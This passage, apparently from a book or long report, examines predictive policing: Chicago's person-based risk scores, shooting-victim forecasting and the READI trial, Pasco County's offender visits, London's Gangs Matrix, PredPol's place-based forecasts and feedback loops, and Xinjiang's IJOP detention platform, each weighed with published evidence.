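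The department now scored everyone it had arrested in four years, which came to 399,412 people by July 2018. A single arrest for a minor offence was enough for a score. Gunshot victims whom police had never arrested could not be scored because victims had no identifying number in the database. Scores stayed the same from August 2016 to January 2019, regardless of what people did.

Officers used the scores to decide whom to visit at home with offers of social services and whom to pursue for tougher prosecution. People who received such a visit could face harsher charges if police arrested them again. From March 2015, scores appeared in arrest reports, where outside agencies could read them. The department also shared scores with the county sheriff. Police staff often misunderstood the scores. Gang members made up 16.3 percent of the people with scores, but one district commander thought the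 share was about 95 percent, and an intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was a gang member.

The institute told the evaluators that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is far better than the first version's result, but the outcome included offenders as well as victims, and police know about offenders mainly through arrests. If officers search the list for suspects after a shooting, as the department said they did, some of those arrests happen because of the list. Nobody has measured how much of the 29 percent this feedback loop explains.

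The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its $3.8 million in federal grants ran out. In August of that year, the police still had not obtained a copy of the algorithm from the institute.

### Forecasting who will be shot

The best evidence that shootings are predictable comes from *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2022), whose model forecast who would be shot, fatally or not, in the next 18 months, rather than who would be arrested. Fewer than 10 percent of nonfatal shootings in Chicago led to an arrest in the early 2010s, so arrest records are a poor measure of who fires guns. Victims are much easier to count, because nearly all seek medical care and Illinois requires hospitals to report gunshot wounds to police.

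Heller and colleagues used police records from 1999 to 2019 and 1,411 facts about each person, including arrests, injuries and the histories of people involved in the same incidents. Their algorithm builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They trained it on earlier years and tested it on 327,181 people over the 18 months from April 2018, using only information from before that date.

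Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, 83 (16.6 percent) became shooting victims, which is 106 times the rate for the city. In Pollanen's formula, the top-500 label has a likelihood ratio of about 23, compared with 2 to 6 for courtroom tools. Part of the difference arises because a threshold strict enough to label so few people picks out only the clearest cases.

The other 417 were not shot, and the 500 included only 2 percent of the city's 4,244 victims in that period. A list of 4,244 people would have included 486 victims, or 11.5 percent of the total. A third of all victims had too little recent police contact to receive a score. Much simpler methods came close to the full model. An ordinary linear regression using ten facts about each person found 419 of the 486.

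The predicted risks for Black people also matched the rates at which they were later shot, even though police had recorded Black residents far more often than others. Arrest-based scores cannot pass this test. The model slightly overestimated the danger to the highest-risk Hispanic people. Predictions that match a group's average can still rank its members in the wrong order, because heavier policing of some streets could push the wrong individuals up the ranking. Anyone who acts only on the highest scores will also deal almost entirely with young Black men and miss nearly all the women who are shot.

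### What happened when the offer was a job

READI Chicago, a programme run by charities in five of the city's most violent neighbourhoods, used a closely related model to find men to help. It offered them 18 months of paid work and group therapy that taught them to notice and question the thoughts that lead to violence. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the programme in a randomised trial with 2,456 men. The algorithm identified some of them, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods referred others, and a smaller number came from prisons and jails. The researchers shared nothing about the algorithm's choices with the police.

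All three routes led to men in great danger. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimisations per 100 men over 20 months, 52 times the city's average. Fifty-five percent of the men who received an offer attended at least one day, a high share for people whom services rarely reach.

Whether the programme reduced violence is less certain. The researchers' main measure, chosen in advance, was an index of shooting and homicide victimisation, arrests for shootings and homicides, and arrests for other serious violence. It showed no statistically significant change. Arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 65 percent among participants, or 2.2 per 100 men, but this result is not statistically significant after adjusting for the several outcomes tested (p = 0.13). Because shootings cost society so much, Bhatt and colleagues still estimate benefits of 4 to 18 times the programme's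 cost.

The effects were clearer among men whom outreach workers had referred. Their arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79 percent and their victimisations by 43 percent, although the second figure is only marginally significant after adjustment (p = 0.08). The men the algorithm selected had higher predicted risk on average but benefited less. Outreach workers said they often passed over men who were not "ready" to change, so they may have been choosing people likely to accept help. But even among their referrals, violence fell only for men whom the algorithm also rated high-risk, so the two methods seem to have worked better together than either did alone.

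*Why Might READI Chicago Work to Reduce Gun Violence?* (Grewal, Kang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the therapy may have been essential, because earlier job programmes had not reduced violence by themselves. The trial tested the whole package, so it cannot separate the effects of its parts.

### Why a good ranking is not enough

A risk score estimates what will happen to someone if nothing changes. The value of acting on it depends on how much the action changes that outcome, which is a different quantity. Put as a formula,

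net benefit per person = r × e × B − c,

where r is the person's risk, e is the share of that risk the action removes, B is the harm a shooting causes, and c is everything the action costs, including harm to the person on the list.

For Heller and colleagues' top 500, r is 0.166, and they take B to be about $2.3 million. An action that halved the risk would be worth 0.166 × 0.5 × $2.3 million, or about $190,900 per person, before costs. If the action doesn't reduce the risk, e is zero and only the cost remains, however good the ranking. Saunders and colleagues' results suggest that e was close to zero in the Chicago pilot.

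The harm also falls on everyone listed, including the 417 people who would not have been shot. A job offer would harm them little, but repeated police visits or a tougher prosecution would harm them a great deal.

Defenders of police lists reply that victims and offenders are often the same people, so a list of likely victims is also a list of likely gunmen. There is some truth in this. Saunders and colleagues note a large overlap, and the people in Heller and colleagues' highest-risk group also had more arrests for shootings than others. But because so few shootings lead to an arrest, nobody can check how many gunmen or innocent people such a list would include. In the published version of their paper, Heller and colleagues write that legal, ethical and practical barriers "should prevent" using their predictions to direct law enforcement.

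### Pasco County

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, shows how large c can become. It drew up a list of "prolific offenders" from arrest histories and analysts' judgements, and repeatedly sent deputies to their homes. The programme began in 2011, according to Southern Legal Counsel, which later won a court ruling that the office had unlawfully withheld records about it.

Robert Jones, whose teenage son was a target of the visits, said deputies came to the family's home hundreds of times between May 2015 and May 2016. They arrested his son 16 times and Jones six times, once over long grass and once over the house numbers on a home he rented, according to FOX 13 News' *Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*. A former deputy said officers had orders to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue", as quoted by the Institute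 for Justice (2021), whose lawyers represented Jones and three other residents. The Institute for Justice (2025) later added that one deputy had boasted in a performance review of giving a mother so many citations that she was evicted.

The office kept a separate list of schoolchildren "at risk" of offending. According to Techdirt's *Florida Sheriff’s Office Agrees To End ‘Predictive Policing’ Program*, a child could be listed for one D grade in a semester, three or four absences in a quarter, or having been the victim of a crime. These are common in any school, so the list was bound to include many children who would never offend.

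Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024) reports that in 2022 the sheriff's office said it would not apologise for the programme, which it said had connected past offenders with help and reduced crime. But the Tampa Bay Times, whose 2020 investigation exposed the programme, had found that property crime fell about as much in neighbouring jurisdictions, so the fall in Pasco does not show that the visits caused it. Visits that end in arrests for long grass also add to the arrest records the office used to compile its list.

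The residents sued in March 2021. Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024), written for the Institute for Justice, reports that in December 2024, on the eve of the trial, the sheriff admitted that the programme had repeatedly violated the Constitution and promised never to resume it. A risk fund for Florida's sheriffs paid the $105,000 settlement, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*. The sum was small for a programme that had lasted more than a decade, and it did not come from the sheriff's own budget.

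### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012, after riots the previous summer. Officers decided who was on the list by nominating people they believed to be in gangs. A computer then gave each person a harm score, using a formula based on recorded violence, weapons offences and police intelligence, and the score placed them in a red, amber or green band.

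The human rights group Amnesty International examined the list in *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018). In October 2017 the list named 3,806 people, of whom 78 percent were Black, compared with 27 percent of those responsible for serious youth violence, according to police figures. About 40 percent of those listed had a harm score of zero. Some people were listed because they had been victims of gang violence.

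In November 2018 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, found that the matrix had led to serious breaches of data protection law. The police had not clearly separated victims from offenders, had shared the list too freely with other public bodies, and in some boroughs had kept informal lists of people they had removed from the official one. In 2017 an official at Newham council emailed an unredacted version with details of 203 people to 44 recipients, and it later reached rival gang members. Serious gang violence followed in the borough, and some of the victims were on the list, but the regulator could not establish that the leak had caused the violence.

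A 2018 review for London's mayor found that people offended less after police added them to the matrix, which offers some support for it. But police tend to add people when their offending is at its height, so some decline would follow anyway. Without a comparison group like the one in Chicago, the figures cannot show whether the matrix itself reduced offending. In 2022 the police settled a legal challenge by accepting that the matrix had operated unlawfully, and agreed to remove more than a thousand people in the lowest risk band. They closed it in February 2024 and replaced it with another tool, the Violence Harm Assessment.

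### Britain's attempt to predict murderers

The British justice ministry has studied whether official records can identify people likely to kill. In April 2025, the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents it had obtained about the project. The ministry first called the project the "homicide prediction project" and later renamed it "sharing data to improve risk assessment". It combined ministry records with police data, including Greater Manchester Police data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people.

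Statewatch and the ministry disagreed about whose data the project had used. The documents list information on mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability, as well as the age at which someone first appeared in police records as a victim. Statewatch concluded that the project had used data on people with no convictions. The ministry replied that it had used only data on people with at least one conviction, that the work was research into the risks posed by people on probation, and that it would publish a report. By the ministry's account, the model was not yet informing decisions about anyone.

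Murder is much harder to predict than shootings in Chicago. Suppose that one person in 2,000 on probation went on to kill, and that a model flagged future killers at ten times the rate of everyone else. The model would be better than existing courtroom tools, but only about one in 200 of the people it flagged would go on to kill.

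## Crime maps and predictions that confirm themselves, from 2010

Police departments also began to forecast where crime would happen, without naming anyone. Crime analysts had long drawn maps of hot spots, the small areas with the most recorded crime, so commanders could send patrols there. From about 2010, researchers and companies developed software that redrew these maps every day. The best-known product was PredPol, whose makers renamed it Geolitica in 2021. Forecasting areas can also create feedback loops, although it seems milder than listing people.

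### Treating crimes like earthquakes

After a burglary, the risk of another one nearby rises for a while, much as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, describe the model behind PredPol, which borrows this idea from seismology. It divides a city into boxes of 150 by 150 metres and estimates the rate of crime in each box n at time t:

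λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

The first term, μₙ, is the box's constant background rate. The sum adds a boost for every earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of crime i. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes each crime sets off, and ω is the rate at which the boost fades. If θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, a burglary today adds 0.02 expected crimes per day at first and about half as much a week later. Over all later days, the boost adds up to 0.2 expected crimes.

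Nobody can see which crimes set off others, so the software estimates this. It starts with rough values for μ, θ and ω, and calculates the probability that each crime followed from an earlier one rather than from the background rate. It then uses those probabilities to improve the three values, and repeats both steps until the values stop changing. In the trials, it did this every morning with the past year's crimes and marked the 20 boxes with the highest rates on a map. It used only the time, place and type of each crime, and no information about residents.

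### The trials in Kent and Los Angeles

Mohler and colleagues first compared the software with police crime analysts, using only days when patrols were not following the map being tested. The software and the analysts each picked 20 boxes per shift. The table shows the share of crimes that then happened inside those boxes.

| Area | Software | Analyst | Random boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 9.8% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
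| Sevenoaks, Kent | 6.8% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 4.7% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The software did better than the analysts in all three areas, though even its best maps missed nine crimes in ten. Its maps changed little over time. In Southwest Los Angeles, 97 percent of its boxes were the same the next day and 62 percent were the same a month later, compared with 27 and 3 percent for the analyst, who tended to follow the latest crimes. Some of the software's advantage may have come from repeatedly choosing places with chronic crime, which a simple count over the past year would also find. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of maps of crime from the past three and seven days, but not with that of a one-year count.

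They then tested the maps on patrol in three Los Angeles police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. The divisions' trials partly overlapped and totaled 510 test days. Each day, officers received either the software's map or the analyst's, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers did not know there were two kinds. They had orders to spend their spare time in the boxes. On the software's days, every extra 1,000 minutes in the boxes was associated with about one fewer crime in the division. At average patrol levels, that is 4.3 fewer crimes a week out of 58, or 7.4 percent. On the analysts' days, the estimated effect was about half as large and not statistically significant.

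The 7.4 percent figure compares average patrols in the boxes with no patrols there, but CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents it as a significant improvement over patrols that followed the analysts' maps. Two of the trial's authors later wrote that their estimates were too imprecise to show that the software had reduced crime more than the analysts had. The published figures support them, since the difference between the two effects is smaller than its standard error.

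The 7.4 percent figure is also questionable because the researchers randomised the maps but not the time officers spent in the boxes. Officers have more spare time when fewer people call the police, so low crime may have led to longer patrols, rather than longer patrols reducing crime. Two of the researchers had co-founded PredPol, and three others sat on its advisory board.

### Shreveport and Plainfield

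In 2012 police in Shreveport, Louisiana, tested their own model, which estimated each month how likely a property crime was in every 400-foot square. RAND's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (2014) describes the trial. The police grouped six districts by crime level and randomly chose three to receive the forecasts. The other three used ordinary maps of recent crime. Both sets of districts ran extra patrols on overtime.

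Compared with the same months of 2011, property crimes per district over the seven months fell from 357 to 318 with the forecasts and from 324 to 300 without them. The difference between those two declines could easily be due to chance. But the trial was too small to give the researchers a good chance of detecting a fall in crime of less than about 30 percent, so the result is weak evidence either way. In the first four months, two of the districts with forecasts had significantly less crime than their comparison districts, but their officers were also working far more overtime then, and gaps of that size had appeared in earlier years without any forecasts. Some officers who saw the new maps said they already knew where the hot spots were. *Was the pope to blame?* reports a similar problem in another randomised trial, in which property crimes were too rare in such small areas to give a clear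 answer.

The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, examined PredPol's accuracy in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Police there paid $20,500 for the first year but said they never used the software to direct patrols. This made Plainfield a good test site, because patrols following the forecasts could not have prevented crimes or added records. *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) set aside 129 predictions where an officer had happened to visit the box and compared the other 23,631 with crime reports from February to December 2018. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the right type in the box during the right shift, which lasted almost 12 hours.

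Fewer than 100 of the predictions, or under 0.5 percent, were correct. The rate was 0.6 percent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 percent for burglaries. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) led with the overall rate, which is a harsh measure because the software made about 80 predictions a day, while the city had only 336 reported crimes of the relevant types in the whole period. Even if every crime had matched a prediction, only about 1.4 percent of the predictions would have been correct.

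The share of crimes that the software predicted is more informative. It was 34 of the 336, or 10 percent. In Maidstone the software had predicted a similar share, but with boxes covering 0.11 percent of a far larger area. Plainfield dropped the software, and in October 2023 The Markup reported that the company would close at the end of that year.

### How a prediction can confirm itself

Police learn of some offences, such as drug dealing, mainly by finding them on patrol. More patrols in an area therefore lead to more records there, which raise the area's forecast. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) gives a proof of how this feedback loop behaves in a simple case.

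One officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds one ball for every past crime record, coloured by area. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and visits the area it represents. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. No ball is added for the other area, even if crimes happened there.

Suppose a visit to A finds a crime 10 percent of the time and a visit to B 11 percent of the time. If b is B's share of the balls, the probability that the next record comes from B is

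0.11b / (0.11b + 0.10(1 − b)).

When b is 50 percent, this probability is 52.4 percent, which is B's true share of the crime and so the correct share of the officer's time. But once b rises to 52.4 percent, the probability is 54.8 percent, and it stays above b until b reaches 100 percent. B's share therefore keeps rising on average. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100 percent in the long run, so the officer ends up ignoring A even though A has almost as much crime.

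If the two areas have exactly the same crime rate, no one can ever learn this from the records, because B's share settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the luck of the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely.

The proof applies to the long run, which can be very long when two areas are so similar. The table shows the urn's average path in the 10 and 11 percent example, starting with 50 records from each area.

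| Total records | B's share of records |
|---|---|
| 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |

With one visit a day, the officer would need about 250 years to reach 10,000 records. Over any realistic period, the starting records matter more than the drift. If police used to patrol A more heavily, the urn might begin with 60 records from A and 40 from B, and B, which has more crime, would not catch up until there were about 7,000 records. In this example the loop mainly preserves an old bias. The drift is faster when the areas differ more, or when the software drops old crimes from its data, which gives each new record more weight.

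Reports from victims slow the drift, because they arrive whether or not police are in the area. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports cannot remove the error entirely, but by their formula it can become small. In the same example, B's correct share of the visits is 52.4 percent. It ends up with 62 percent if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the data, and 54 percent if they carry half. Runaway policing is therefore mostly a danger with offences that police discover themselves, and dissent is usually one of these. A planned march has no victim to report it, and informers can report only from the places where a security service has recruited them.

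Ensign and colleagues also offer a correction, which is to discard some of what police find in the areas they visit most. When the officer finds a crime in one area, it goes into the urn only with a probability equal to the other area's share of visits. Suppose 90 percent of visits go to B. The expected number of new records per day is then

- from B: 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099
- from A: 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090

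Both lines contain the factor 0.9 × 0.1, so it cancels, and records arrive in the ratio of 11 to 10, the same as the true crime rates. Police can apply the correction to the data without changing the forecasting software. However, in this example it discards about 83 percent of the crimes the officer finds. It also fails if the officer stops visiting A altogether, because then there are no records from A to keep. Finally, it assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they record conduct in one area that they would overlook in the other, that difference will appear in the urn as a difference in crime.

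### Simulations with city data

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested the idea on Oakland, California. According to Ensign and colleagues, Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on past police records of drug crime. To estimate real drug use for comparison, they built an artificial population of likely drug users from public health data. When they fed newly discovered crimes back into the algorithm, its forecasts moved well away from that estimate and it repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods. These were mainly minority and low-income areas, according to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026).

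Ensign and colleagues used the same data to test their urn model and their correction. Policing in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 percent of patrols to the busier of two Oakland neighbourhoods. They gave each ball in the urn a 1 percent chance of disappearing each day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. Without the correction, the model was sending every patrol to the busier neighbourhood within 1,000 days. With it, the share settled near 56.7 percent. They then ran 300 one-year simulations of PredPol itself. Its uncorrected forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right level, while the corrected forecasts fluctuated around that level.

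PredPol's founders reasonably objected that Lum and Isaac's Oakland study used drug crime, whereas their software forecast burglaries and car thefts, which victims usually report. But reporting rates also vary between districts. Semsar and colleagues describe work by Nil-Jana Akpinar and co-authors, who generated artificial crimes for Bogotá, Colombia, and removed some from each district to match the local reporting rate. Both a PredPol-style model and a simple moving average then predicted too few hot spots in districts where people rarely reported crimes. The simulation included no patrols, so this bias arises without a feedback loop.

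According to US government figures from 2012, cited by The Markup, Black, Latino and poorer victims were more likely to report crimes than White and richer ones. Reports could therefore steer patrols towards Black, Latino and poorer neighbourhoods even where crime is no higher.

The Oakland simulation also did not show whether ordinary hot-spot maps would have done any better. Semsar and colleagues simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore, starting in January 2019, to compare PredPol's model with two such maps. One map used the past month's crimes, as police commonly do, and the other used a longer history, like PredPol. Each day, the model or map assigned 40 or 400 officers to neighbourhoods. Each officer had a 50 percent chance of detecting each crime in the neighbourhood, so k officers detected it with probability 1 − 0.5ᵏ. The next forecast used the detected crimes and, in half the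 scenarios, a random 40 percent of all crimes to represent victims' reports. The researchers ran the simulation with all types of crime and with aggravated assaults alone, which, combined with the two officer numbers and the two reporting settings, made eight scenarios.

| Result over 300 days | PredPol | One-month map | Longer-history map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which policing became more unequal between neighbourhoods | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

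Averaged over the whole period, PredPol still detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios. In six, it also had the smallest gap between Black and White neighbourhoods in police presence relative to crime. But its lead shrank, and by the last day the longer-history map was the most accurate in six scenarios. Semsar and colleagues suggest that PredPol might do worse over a longer period, which they did not simulate.

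A feedback loop can favour or burden either Black or White neighbourhoods, depending on which crimes the police feed into it. PredPol shifted police towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, but towards White neighbourhoods in most scenarios when it used all crimes. In the latter case, the places it over-policed most often included Mount Vernon and Canton, which are mostly White.

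The simulation treats Baltimore's recorded crimes as all the crimes that happened, so any bias in the records counts as truth. It also gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, which Akpinar's results suggest is a serious simplification, and it assumes that patrols never deter anyone.

### What happened when police used the forecasts

Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, reexamined the Los Angeles trial for racial bias in real arrests. They compared days when officers used the software's map with days when officers used an analyst's. The shares of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly, either across whole divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Officers made about twice as many arrests in the software's boxes as in the analysts', but the software's boxes also had more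 crime. Arrests per crime were about equal in two divisions and lower with the software in the third, at 8.5 percent against 14.9 percent.

This is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the software did not quickly change who was arrested. It does not show that the arrests were fair under either map, as Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge. They also had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. The design is poorly suited to detecting a feedback loop, because the software learned from crimes on both kinds of day. Any bias that built up in the records would have affected its maps regardless of which map officers had used the day before. Each division's trial also lasted eight months at most. Brantingham and Mohler, who were directors of PredPol, write that pessimism "may be warranted" if police give such software data on arrests or on offences that depend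 on officers' discretion.

*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, a 2021 investigation by Gizmodo and The Markup, did find a racial pattern in a larger set of real forecasts, which PredPol made for 38 police departments and sheriff's offices. The fewer White residents an area had, the more likely the software was to predict crime there. A feedback loop could explain this pattern, but so could differences in crime, victims' reporting or past policing, and the predictions alone are not enough to separate these causes.

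The feedback loop also depends on officers following the forecasts, and many may not have. In the 11 places that shared arrest data, The Markup found that arrest rates in the targeted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. Plainfield's officers entered about one in 184 of the predicted boxes, and the department said they did so only by coincidence. Researchers would need records of where officers went to tell whether predictions confirmed themselves elsewhere. Of the 38 departments and offices, only Plainfield supplied enough records to analyse. One other shared two days' worth, and the rest said that they did not have the records or that the records were not public.

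## The platform that flagged people for detention in Xinjiang, from 2016

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China, combined records on residents and sent local officials the names of people to investigate. The officials had to report back on each person, whereas American police departments could rarely say whether their officers had followed a forecast. According to leaked Communist Party documents, the authorities detained two-thirds of the people the platform flagged during one week in June 2017.

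### The attacks and the Strike Hard campaign

Most of the detainees were Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim, Turkic-speaking people of nearly 11 million. In 2009, riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, the country's majority. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which published the leaked documents in 2019 as the China Cables. In 2014, bombs went off at Urumqi's railway station hours after a visit by President Xi Jinping, and attackers bombed a market in the city. That year the government began its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

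In *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, an Associated Press investigation, Kang (2025) interviewed Nureli Abliz, then an engineer for the Xinjiang government, who said that after the station bombing, officials concluded they had not been watching Uyghurs closely enough. In March 2016 CETC, a state-owned military contractor, announced that it had won a contract for a program that would collect information on citizens' everyday behaviour and flag unusual activity to predict terrorism. The authorities have since said that such systems keep Xinjiang safe by targeting terrorists "with precision".

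The mass detentions began in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that the authorities were holding up to a million people in "political education" camps, out of 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in the region.

### What the platform collected

Most of what outsiders know about the IJOP's workings comes from a phone app that officials used to communicate with it. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy in early 2018 and had Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineer it. The researchers had no password, so they could view many of the app's forms but not real people's records or the central system. In *Analysis-Report Chinese Police App "IJOP"* (2018), Cure53 graded its 24 findings by certainty. It classed three as proven: the app has fields for blood type and political views, headquarters sends officers data on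 electricity use, and officers can report tools and materials for making explosives. It graded 15 others as "assumed" because it had found signs of a rights violation but did not know the wider context.

The platform linked its records to each person's national identity number. Procurement documents list cameras, some with facial recognition, and devices that picked up the identifying codes of nearby phones and computers. Some checkpoints had "data doors", gates that collected the codes of people's phones without their knowledge. From July 2016 drivers had to swipe an identity card to buy petrol, so the system could compare the person at the pump with the car's registered owner. The system also received data on electricity use and, it seems, on parcel deliveries.

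Officials gathered much of the rest by visiting people at home. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 people from government agencies, public institutions and state companies to visit households regularly, and some of them filled in the app's forms during these visits. The forms have fields for a person's height, education, religion, bank accounts and car colour, and for relatives' phone numbers.

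One form lists 36 "person types" who need special attention. A few have an obvious connection with violence, such as people who know how to weld and make explosives, or relatives of someone who died setting off a bomb. Others are religious, including unofficial imams and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". Many are neither, such as people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, or had more children than the law allowed. The app also names 51 "network tools" as suspicious. Most are foreign messaging apps, such as WhatsApp and Telegram, or virtual private networks, which can get around internet censorship.

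Another of the 36 types is a person who has already been through political education, so detention was itself a reason for further suspicion. It also affected families. One former detainee told Human Rights Watch that his relatives' identity cards had set off checkpoint alarms ever since the police took him away.

### How a flag became a task

When someone matched one of the platform's rules, the central system sent an alert to an official's phone with the person's details and the problem. The official questioned the person or the family, chose an explanation from a menu, and marked whether the police should investigate further. The answers went back to the central system.

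| Reason for the alert | Some of the explanations on the menu |
|---|---|
| Household used an unusual amount of electricity | New appliances; renovation; farmer; no explanation |
| Identity card had gone "off-grid" | Working elsewhere; in hospital; left Xinjiang; in political education |
| Driver was not the car's registered owner | Borrowed; bought or sold; rented |
| Person had been abroad "for too long" | Study; business; tourism |

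The second row shows that the platform could lose track of people because the state had locked them up, and then send an official to find out where they were. When a checkpoint picked someone out, the app could give one of three instructions: collect information, hold for questioning, or arrest immediately.

Many alerts concerned people who had done nothing unusual themselves. The app prompted officials to investigate the relatives of people who had gone abroad, could not be contacted, or had a new phone number. Such rules quickly multiply the number of suspects. If 1 percent of the population matched a rule and each had ten relatives who did not, investigating the relatives as well could put 11 percent under suspicion. Precision would almost certainly fall, because the evidence against the relatives is weaker.

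The app also scored officials on how well they completed their tasks, and it logged their location whenever they submitted information. Failure could be dangerous, since the campaign also detained officials it judged disloyal. Officials therefore had more reason to finish their forms than to fill them in carefully. One who spoke to Human Rights Watch in 2019 described asking villagers leading questions, such as whether they had just been working in the fields, and recording that everything was fine if they said yes. There were too many tasks to do them all seriously. If anyone trained a model on those reports, it would have learned, in part, which answers closed a case fastest.

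### Rules, points and machine learning

Human Rights Watch found from the app that much of the IJOP appears to consist of conditional rules, such as "if the driver is not the registered owner, investigate the driver". This seems simpler than the system described to ICIJ by James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who helped to authenticate the China Cables. He called the IJOP a "cybernetic brain" that replaced human judgement with artificial intelligence.

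The leaked bulletins that party security officials sent to local officials also contain such rules. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017) describes one search that could have been done with just the account records and a spreadsheet. It found at least 4,122 people who had used the same identity card to open and close an account three or more times since September 2015.

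Learned models played some part. The app used facial recognition from the Chinese company Face++ to check people against the photographs on their identity cards, though this identifies people and doesn't predict their behavior. The electricity alerts may have relied on a statistical model of normal use. Researchers from CETC and the Xinjiang police published an article on using people's patterns of electricity use to predict how much of a threat they posed. Nobody outside has established that the platform used their method, and Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box".

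It is unclear who wrote the main software. Procurement notices list a CETC subsidiary as the IJOP's supplier, but leaked emails led Kang to Landasoft, a Chinese company that had sold IBM's police software. The two companies may have built different parts.

According to Kang, officials calculated a risk score after the software had picked someone out. Landasoft's program compiled a file on each person, with tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials then questioned the person before computing the score and deciding whether to detain them. They classed people as high, medium or low risk, often by deducting points from 100 for such things as growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

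This is a hand-written checklist, like the HCR-20 for psychiatric patients, but it also scores ethnicity. Suppose officials deducted ten points for each factor. A clean-shaven Uyghur of 30 would have 80 points, and a Han Chinese person of the same age would have 90. Every Uyghur loses the same ten points, so the deduction cannot help officials tell a dangerous Uyghur from a harmless one. It only moves all Uyghurs closer to the threshold, which has the same effect as setting a stricter threshold for them.

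The software also had ordinary faults. Landasoft's emails show engineers hurrying to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the program had classed as high-risk. According to Abliz, superiors nevertheless told officers that "computers cannot lie".

### One week in June 2017

*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019) covers 19 to 25 June 2017 in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang, where roughly 10 million people live. That week the platform flagged 24,412 "suspicious persons", about one resident in 400. Some 16,000 of them were in Kashgar. In the English translation, the figures for the four prefectures add up to 24,612, so one of the numbers must be wrong. The Irish Times' *China Cables* reports what officials did with the names.

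| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Unexplained | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials detained the 16,389 people in the first two rows, or 67 percent of those flagged. That was 89 percent of the 18,485 people whom they either detained or put under surveillance. ICIJ reports that some of the 5,508 people in the fourth row were missing, while others had died and someone else was using their identity cards. The bulletin also described some students and government officials as "difficult to handle".

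At that pace, the authorities would have detained about 850,000 people in a year in these four prefectures alone, close to the million that Human Rights Watch cites for the whole region. Outsiders do not know whether other weeks were similar.

The 67 percent measures how far officials followed the platform, not how accurate it was. If the platform had picked the 24,412 names at random and officials had treated them the same way, the table would be identical. Nobody can calculate the platform's precision, because nobody knows what the detained people would otherwise have done.

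When German police checked their airline passenger matches, they could compare a birth date or a photograph, and they rejected nearly all of them. Officials in Xinjiang had no such check. Another of the leaked bulletins ordered detention wherever suspicion of terrorism could not be "ruled out", and hardly any evidence can rule out a future crime. In Andirin and colleagues' model, this instruction puts the cutoff for acting close to zero.

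One of the grounds for suspicion was using Zapya, an app that passes files between nearby phones without an internet connection. According to a bulletin of 29 June 2017, the platform had identified 1,869,100 Uyghur users of the app, and the party told local officials to screen them. By the party's own count, 32 of them had joined terrorist organisations. If using Zapya counts as a flag, about one in 58,000 flags was correct.

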